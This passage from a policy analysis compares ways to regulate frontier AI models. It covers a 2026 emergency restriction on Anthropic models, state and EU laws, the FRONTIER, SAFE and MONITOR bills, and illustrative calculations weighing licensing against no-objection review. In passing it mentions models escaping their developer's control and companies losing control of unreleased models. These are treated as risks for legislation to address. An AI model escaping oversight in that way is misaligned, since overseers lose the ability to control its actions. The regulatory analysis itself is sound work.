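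A duty to give reasons would let other developers learn from each case. They can't tell from the public record whether Fable 5 came back because of the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or a change of mind about the danger. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which a written decision would have had to explain.

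The lack of a deadline matters more for a restriction than for the review, because a developer may release its model after the 30 days end. On 12 June, Anthropic could not know whether its models would be offline for a week or a year. The senators argue that such uncertainty drives customers to Chinese models, and they mention that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence of what customers did, but a business that had built its software on Fable 5 would have good reason to arrange a substitute.

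A statute can let officials act quickly in an emergency, which answers an objection that defenders of the present arrangement could raise. Officials should not have to hold a hearing before responding to a jailbreak that lets anyone attack a power grid. The 1962 law lets the government suspend a drug in an emergency and hold the hearing promptly afterwards, and several of the bills before Congress would create a similar power for AI.

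Without such a law, a developer has little chance of a formal appeal. The executive order gives developers no rights in court, and Congress exempted most decisions under the export control act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, as Anthropic's customer did, but that argument concerns what counts as an export, so a judge could decide it without considering whether the model was dangerous.

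## Filing, blocking or licensing: AI laws in force and bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. Under these laws, a developer must publish or file safety information and may then release its model without approval. In 2023 stricter rules seemed likely. OpenAI was then openly calling for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS sees a consensus forming since then around safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe dangers and how it will respond if it finds them.

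Some members of Congress now want stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require a licence.

### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

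Other information goes only to the state. About every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to a death. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

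The office can read these reports but cannot stop a release. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer misstates a risk or breaks its own framework. Because the developer writes that framework, the law punishes broken promises more readily than weak ones. It would be much easier to prove a violation by a company that promised five specific tests and ran four than by one that promised only to test appropriately.

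New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed official approval, but the state could have sued them for releasing such a model. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to replace most of it with rules close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

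Illinois also has a law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU demands more of developers and gives its officials more power. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and test the model, including by attacking it.

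A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the day of release, a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's officials have no comparable power over a model already in use. Before release, however, the default is the same as in California,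 and a model can go on sale even if the AI Office has not read the developer's report.

### FRONTIER and its private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered matters such as mass layoffs linked to AI. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The part on frontier models became a separate bill only seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July.

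The July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Each tier also carries the duties of those above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by release; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
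| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Publish and follow a framework; yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop or release a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. Unlike a licence application, the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no grounds for refusing it.

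The bill does more than California's law to address weak frameworks, because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so the regulator would have no way to bring a dangerous model under the law if it used less computing power than that. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models with far less computing power than they used.

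The largest developers would also need an IVO, a private assessor with a government licence. The developer would have to give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate.

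Precautions are good enough if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard for an auditor to apply. An engineer can measure how often a filter blocks requests for help with a pathogen, but weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic is closer to a political judgement. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

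An IVO could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise, a developer could release a model after a bad report but would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections, but the bill itself sets no penalty for leaving a weakness unfixed.

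Developers would choose and pay their IVOs, as European device makers do with notified bodies. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It does give IVOs one strong reason to be strict, because an IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

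Victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. French courts held TÜV Rheinland at fault for missing an obvious gap in a manufacturer's purchases, but an IVO that made the same mistake would owe no damages. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried on Capitol Releases that he wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". With this immunity, that accountability would have to come almost entirely from the risk of losing a licence.

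The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, IVOs and changes to models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, points out that the bill sets up this office in a single line of its definitions. The office could charge fees only to cover the cost of the register. Congress would have to fund everything else, and the EPA's experience with new chemicals suggests that the funding might not be enough.

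### How a FRONTIER emergency order would work

Under the July text, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The emergency order could be narrow, for example excluding one group of users or requiring one safeguard, so officials could respond to a jailbreak without taking the model away from everyone.

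The catastrophe is about the same as in California's law, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways. It could give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It could carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" is less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would surely argue that Congress meant something more urgent, and the courts would have to decide.

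The procedure has five steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
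3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times but needs a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

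If the secretary takes no further action after the provisional order, the restriction on the developer's model ends, and the secretary cannot repeat the order without materially different facts. The secretary could restrict a model for at most 135 days on one written finding.

The government also bears a light burden of proof. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting, where officials can suspend a company on adequate evidence, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is much less than proof that something is more likely than not. The secretary may pick the hearing officer. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not merely because the judge disagreed about the danger.

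Under FRONTIER, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. An episode like the export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days in June, could therefore begin and end without judicial review. Anthropic would still have been better off, because it would have received the evidence, an expiry date for the order, and a written list of conditions for lifting it.

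It is less clear whether the secretary could have justified an order in June. Anthropic found that eight other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5, which would help it argue that the assistance was already publicly available. But the bill's exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". Officials could also respond that a capability is still dangerous when several companies' models have it.

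The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause was presumably a response to the June letter. But a future secretary could repeat Lutnick's stated reason, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and argue that the clause does not apply.

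Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

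### The December revision

Trahan's revised bill keeps the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models, and still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The most important change is that it leaves stronger state laws alone. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, audits or incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

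The change meets one demand in a letter that the advocacy group ARI and many other organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to require independent audits and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Their main demand was for government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards. FRONTIER only partly meets that demand, since each developer would still write its own framework.

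There is a practical case for letting companies write their own rules, because they know their models best and a standard that Congress or an agency fixed in 2026 might be out of date within a year. The coalition answers that the companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If that is so, outsiders cannot judge whether a company's rules are any good, and a published framework is weak protection.

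### SAFE: government evaluators inside the companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would satisfy the coalition more fully. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

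Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

Evaluators inside the company could catch problems that a check at release would miss, such as a model that does harm or escapes control while the developer is still using it internally. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their views. TÜV's auditors also grew close to their client, though government evaluators, unlike TÜV, would not depend on the company for fees.

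Under SAFE, CAISI could also require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

On their account, the secretary acts to block a model rather than to approve it. The developer could probably release a model if it met the standards, the evaluators had finished their tests and the secretary said nothing. The 1938 drug law was similar in that makers had to prove safety but did not need explicit approval. One risk is that a model the evaluators had tested badly or in a hurry would be released by default.

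The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER's July text is no faster. The Under Secretary would have six months to write the IVO rules, and developers would then not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence.

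### MONITOR: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that would create full licensing. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, and could not treat the government's silence as approval. IVOs would do the testing, as in FRONTIER. These private bodies would produce the evidence and a public official would decide, whereas under European device law a private body does both.

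Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits OpenAI's experience in June, but a licensing law could also include the published standards, timelines and appeals that Schiff and four other senators requested in August. Under a licensing law without a firm timetable, a developer would be worse off than it is now, because it would have no legal right to stop waiting for approval.

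In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions and argued that legislation should require them.

In September, negotiators working on an earlier Senate draft were considering a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and a government power to block unsafe models. The same draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills would have displaced stronger state laws.

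### Proposals from Anthropic, Amodei and Ball

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it arguably made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. A law can have that effect if it stops officials from using the general powers they now rely on and gives them few new powers instead. FRONTIER's July text also bars the use of some of those powers, but it creates the emergency order in exchange.

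A month later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that a developer with a model much stronger than its predecessors wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

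The waiting period is unusual because it regulates how a developer uses its own model, even if the model is never released to the public. It would work much like the FDA's 30-day rule for human trials if officials could use the time to test the model and object. Otherwise it would only delay the developer, though the delay might give people inside the company time to notice a problem. The proposal would also need a workable definition of "much stronger", since a developer that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This rule would bind the leading companies first, though they may well gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

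*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the best-known case for relying on private bodies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed that government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would in return be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

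Ball reasoned that regulators lack the expertise to write good rules for such a new technology, while lawsuits produce standards slowly and unpredictably, after harm has occurred. Private certifiers could revise their rules as they learned, and government could withdraw authority from the bad ones. But developers would shop for the easiest certificate. Government oversight would help only if officials could recognise a lax certifier before a disaster, which takes much of the expertise Ball thinks they lack.

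FRONTIER's IVOs resemble Ball's certifiers, but the largest developers would have to use them, and the July text gives the legal shield to the verifier instead of the developer. SAFE does the opposite of Ball's proposal and makes developers more exposed to lawsuits.

The comparison below leaves out Anthropic's draft because a leaked text under discussion does not reliably show what the company would support after Amodei's plan.

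| Proposal | Who must show what | By when | What silence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Developer discloses its risks; government must justify stopping a model | Report by release; final order within 45 days of a provisional one | Release |
| SAFE | Developer must meet government standards | Before internal use or release | Probably release, after testing |
| MONITOR | Developer must win approval | Before release | Nothing |
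| Amodei's plan | Developer assesses the risk; outsiders test the model | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Probably use, after the wait |
| Ball's plan | Developer satisfies a private certifier, if it wants legal protection | No deadline | Release, without the protection |

### Objections to licensing

Many critics of licensing doubt that the government could run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a blueprint with a gate before release, argues that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A shortage of either would delay models under MONITOR and would probably lead to less thorough testing under SAFE.

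Government assessment of frontier AI is more manageable because few companies develop it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that at this scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. A few hundred good evaluators might be enough, but the government would have to compete for them with AI companies, where they can earn far more building models than testing them.

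A second difficulty is that a licence requires someone to say what counts as safe. Carpenter and Ezell raised this in 2024, and nobody has fully solved it. Under FRONTIER, the government avoids this problem for most releases by judging only the worst cases. That makes the government's job easier, but officials may learn of a dangerous ability only after people have started to use it.

Licensing also concentrates power. An official who can withhold a licence can punish a company for its politics or demand favours unrelated to safety. The government's blacklisting of Anthropic is a reason to take this risk seriously. Written reasons, deadlines and appeals would reduce the risk but not remove it. The present system has few of these protections, so the risk is a better argument for drafting licensing rules carefully than for keeping the present system.

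Developers might also challenge a licensing requirement in court as a restraint on speech. In a 2000 case about export licences for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could try to extend that ruling to them. The argument would be weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, and courts often accept restrictions that target what software does rather than what it expresses. But the risk that a court would strike down the requirement is a reason for Congress to define narrowly the danger it is meant to prevent.

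An American licence alone could not control the use of foreign models. Congress could forbid companies to offer an unlicensed Chinese model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading the weights. A licence would still cover the most capable models, since the best open models are some months behind them. This would give governments and companies those months to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws found with the stronger models.

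None of the bills is likely to become law in its present form. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In his June order, Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. SAFE, which has one Republican among its three sponsors, is the only one of the three bills with formal Republican support.

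## Which errors each design invites

The two basic mistakes a regulator can make are letting an unsafe product reach the public and keeping a safe one away. Both took several forms in the cases, which range from food to frontier AI. In the table below, ● marks an error that courts, officials or researchers documented, ○ marks partial or disputed evidence, and ? marks a question that government secrecy leaves open. A dash means that no example came to light, though there may have been some.

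| Error | GRAS | Crops | Chemicals to 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 | Drugs 1938–62 | Drugs since 1962 | EU devices | US frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product never notified | ● | – | – | – | ○ | – | ● | ○ |
| Review late or unfinished | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ? |
| Weak evidence let through | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ? |
| Assessor too close to the maker | ○ | – | – | ○ | – | – | ● | – |
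| Safe products delayed | – | – | – | ● | – | ● | ● | ○ |
| Political use of discretion | – | – | – | ○ | – | – | – | ○ |
| Approval mistaken for a guarantee | – | ● | – | – | – | – | ● | – |

European devices have a mark in the first row because PIP submitted one gel for review and sold another. A licensing law makes it illegal to sell an unreviewed product, but someone still has to detect the illegal sale.

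The clear evidence that safe products had to wait comes from the three licensing systems: chemicals since 2016, drugs since 1962 and European devices. But regulators in those systems also accepted weak evidence, so licensing makes it less likely that unsafe products get through without ruling it out.

The table partly reflects which errors are easy to see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by critics of the agency, argues that the error of delaying a good drug doesn't correct itself, because the patients who would have benefited rarely know it, whereas patients injured by a bad drug expose the mistake. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered human insulin, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor hesitated because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The argument works best for harm that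 is sudden and easy to trace, unlike the harm from trans fats, whose victims were as hard to identify as the patients who missed a good drug.

Political favouritism is also hard to infer from results. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that learns about products while under political pressure, and finds that larger firms can do better even if they have not captured the agency. A run of quick clearances for the leading AI companies would therefore not by itself prove favouritism.

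### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how the default rule affects the two kinds of mistake. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real industry. Suppose companies want to release 100 products, and let:

- *p* be the share of products that are unsafe (0.05);
- *u* be the share that developers submit under a voluntary rule (0.9);
- *c* be the share of submitted products that the regulator reviews in time (0.7);
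- *q* be the chance that a review catches an unsafe product (0.6);
- *f* be the chance that a review rejects a safe product (0.1).

We also assume that developers obey every objection. This assumption favors voluntary consultation, since a crop developer, for example, can legally ignore the FDA's doubts.

If silence permits release, an unsafe product stays off the market only when its developer submits it, the regulator reads the file in time and the reviewers catch the problem. The chance of all three is *ucq*, or 0.378, so about 62 percent of unsafe products go on sale. Under a licence that everyone obeys, an unsafe product goes on sale only if the regulator reads the file and misses the problem, while a safe product stays off the market if reviewers reject it or have not reached it.

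The table adds a third design, no-objection review with compulsory notice, in which *u* equals 1.

| Per 100 products | Voluntary submission | Compulsory notice, silence permits | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and released | *p*(1 − *ucq*) = 3.1 | *p*(1 − *cq*) = 2.9 | *pc*(1 − *q*) = 1.4 |
| Safe and held back | (1 − *p*)*ucf* = 6.0 | (1 − *p*)*cf* = 6.7 | (1 − *p*)(1 − *c* + *cf*) = 35.2 |

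Compared with the voluntary rule, the licence prevents about 1.7 more unsafe releases and holds back about 29 more safe products. The licence is the better rule if one unsafe release harms society more than about 17 times as much as holding back one safe product.

That figure is close to 19, the number of safe products for every unsafe one, because a licence and a no-objection rule with compulsory notice differ only over the 30 products that the regulator has not reviewed. Of these, 1.5 are unsafe and 28.5 are safe, so blocking all 30 is worthwhile if an unsafe product does more than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

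The answer therefore depends heavily on *p*, which is often the least known number. If 1 percent of products are unsafe, the licence beats the voluntary rule only when the loss from releasing an unsafe product is more than about 89 times the loss from holding back a safe one. If 20 percent are unsafe, that threshold falls to less than 4 times.

### When the designs give the same result

If developers submit everything and the regulator reviews it all in time, *u* and *c* both equal 1, and the default rule no longer matters. All three designs then release 2 unsafe products and hold back 9.5 safe ones.

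Hiring reviewers can therefore prevent some of the unsafe releases that a stricter rule would prevent. Under voluntary submission, raising *c* from 0.7 to 1 cuts unsafe releases from 3.1 to 2.3 and holds back only 2.6 more safe products. Preventing each unsafe release this way holds back about 3 safe products instead of 17, though the government also has to pay the reviewers. Under the licence, however, an understaffed agency can look strict merely because it is slow. The same increase in *c* raises unsafe releases from 1.4 to 2, because reviewers wrongly clear some products that had been stuck in the queue.

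Even when every review is on time, the designs can lead to different errors, because the burden of proof changes *q* and *f*. A regulator that must reject a product when the evidence is inconclusive will catch more unsafe products but also turn away more safe ones. For example, if *q* rose to 0.8 and *f* to 0.2, unsafe releases would fall from 2 to 1, and the number of safe products rejected would double to 19. This could matter a great deal for AI models, since the evidence about them is often inconclusive.

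The calculation also treats a delayed product as lost. Of the 35 safe products that the licence holds back, about 28 are only delayed. Suppose the regulator eventually reads every file under the licence, and a delay does a fifth as much harm as a refusal. The licence is then the better design if an unsafe release does about 8 times as much harm as refusing a safe product, rather than 17 times. A delay would matter more for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within months than for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades.

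### What recall is worth

So far, the loss from an unsafe release has been treated as fixed, but a regulator that can recall a product may prevent much of the harm. If recalls prevented 80 percent of it, a licence would be worth having only if the total harm an unsafe product could do were at least about 85 times the loss from holding back a safe one, instead of 17 times.

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) use a two-period model to study this choice. Nobody knows whether an activity is good or bad for society until a company tries it. The regulator can block it at the start, or allow it, see what happens and then decide whether to undo it at a cost. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if it is harmful on average and undoing it later would cost more than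 a certain amount.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A product has a 5 percent chance of doing 30 units of harm a year, and otherwise does 1 unit of good a year. On average it loses 0.55 units a year, which seems a good reason to ban it. But suppose the first year of sales reveals which kind of product it is, and people would use it for ten years after that. If the regulator recalls it when it turns out to be bad, the expected result is:

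- a loss of 0.55 units in the first year;
- a gain of 9.5 units over the next ten years (a 95 percent chance of 10 units);
- a 5 percent chance of having to pay for a recall.

The regulator should allow the product if a recall would cost less than 179 units, and block it if a recall would cost more or be impossible.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that greater uncertainty, with the average unchanged, strengthens the case for allowing the product and learning from it. In their analysis, uncertainty about what the next AI model will do, which advocates of licensing often cite, supports a licence only if the harm would be hard to undo.

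Recall also can't reverse harm. If a bad product did 1,000 units of harm in its first year, the regulator should block it in advance even if recalls were free. An ingredient that gives people stomach pain for a month is a much better candidate for "release and watch" than a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

### Hosted models and open weights

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is technically easy to recall. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived. The developer can also repair such a model without withdrawing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once. The developer can monitor for misuse too. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this policy carried "real costs" with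 customers.

Even a recall that is easy to carry out can be disruptive, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that the nationality rule was impractical to enforce on a shared cloud service, so every customer lost access. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Recalls become more disruptive as businesses come to depend on a model, so a regulator that acts late may find a recall harder to justify. A narrow emergency order, of the kind FRONTIER would allow, would cause less disruption.

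A developer cannot fully recall a model after publishing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove copies, which stops many casual users. But a determined person can find a copy elsewhere, and users of open models can decline updates and remove safeguards. Theft could put a closed model in the same position, though the report identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

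According to the same report, filtering dangerous material out of the training data can prevent people from retraining a model for harm ten times as effectively as defences added after training, although it may also remove useful abilities. The developer has to do this filtering before training, so a regulator that first sees the model a week before release can only check whether it was done.

Defenders of open weights can reply that a new release adds little danger if similar models are already public. This is the right comparison for a single decision, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases can add up to a large one. If regulators consider only how much danger each model adds to the last, they may never find a reason to object.

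A no-objection rule might therefore be enough while a developer hosts a model, but the same model might need a licence before the developer publishes its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar, with several tiers of access, and with release decisions tied to pass-fail tests. The White House's framework takes the opposite approach and leaves out open models.

### Releasing a product in stages

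A regulator can also allow a product to be released in stages, so that a mistake affects fewer people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to decide on public release. They find that a tax on expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes.

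In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by using it more widely, which risks spreading something dangerous that can't be taken back, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that when a company cares less about the harms than society does, or gains more from success, the rule with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may expand the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. It doesn't need to know what the company knows, and it never has a reason to abandon the rule partway through.

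This is a formal argument for limits on growth, such as those CAISI could require under the SAFE bill. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Both are easier with a hosted model, where the developer can count users, than with downloaded weights. The result holds no matter how the company learns about the technology, but even the best limit on growth may not prevent the harm. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly in a larger model, the regulator may have little warning at the stage before.

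### How developers respond to the rule

Developers also adjust to the rule, and a voluntary one probably attracts those with the best evidence. If developers of safe products still submitted 90 percent of them, but developers of unsafe ones submitted only half, unsafe releases would rise from 3.1 to about 4 per 100. The licence would then be worth having if an unsafe release did about 11 times as much harm as holding back a safe product. A high participation rate is therefore reassuring only if the products that aren't submitted are about as safe as those that are.

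The rule also affects how much testing companies do. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do, so more safety research makes the company less likely to succeed in developing the product. The paper mentions an OpenAI team on long-term risks that was promised 20 percent of the company's computing power and did not get it. The regulator in the model cannot investigate until the product is on sale. It can then fine the company or ban the product if it has proof of harm, and it may try to ban the product without proof.

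They find that rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions after release can remove the company's reason to look for harm beforehand. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, finding a harm only exposes the company to a fine. If the regulator bans them, a company could save its product by investigating, but the fine for the harm it reveals would take all the profit. To get companies to test, the regulator has to accept some worse decisions, for example by banning some products without proof or by limiting fines for harms that companies disclose.

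This matches the experience with chemicals before 2016, when companies had little to gain from running tests. Licensing largely avoids the problem, because a company without evidence cannot sell. But a regulator that can ban products without proof of harm may ban harmless ones. Figueroa and colleagues cite the American ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, as an example of excessive caution, since other countries found little evidence that it was harmful.

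In their model, a company with competitors investigates less than a monopolist would, because it could lose the lead by doing safety work. But the chance that at least one company finds the harm can go up, because several are looking. That helps most when one company's discovery also applies to its rivals' products, as a new kind of jailbreak often does.

A company can also try to make recall harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which began merging WhatsApp's systems with its own and so made a later break-up more difficult. An AI developer that feared a recall could rush to build its model into hospitals and banks, or publish the weights. The threat of a later ban can also discourage a company from starting a project that would be good for society on average. A regulator might then do better to decide once, in advance, and promise not to reopen the matter. Such a promise is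 dangerous if users keep discovering new abilities in a model after its release.

Reviewers' mistakes may also affect some companies more than others. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public tests before applying. When testing is short, wrong approvals are more likely for large companies, which can test more cheaply, and wrong rejections mainly affect small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. AI evaluations are short by the standards of drug trials, so a regulator might need to be most sceptical of the companies with the most impressive submissions.

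### Lawsuits instead of review

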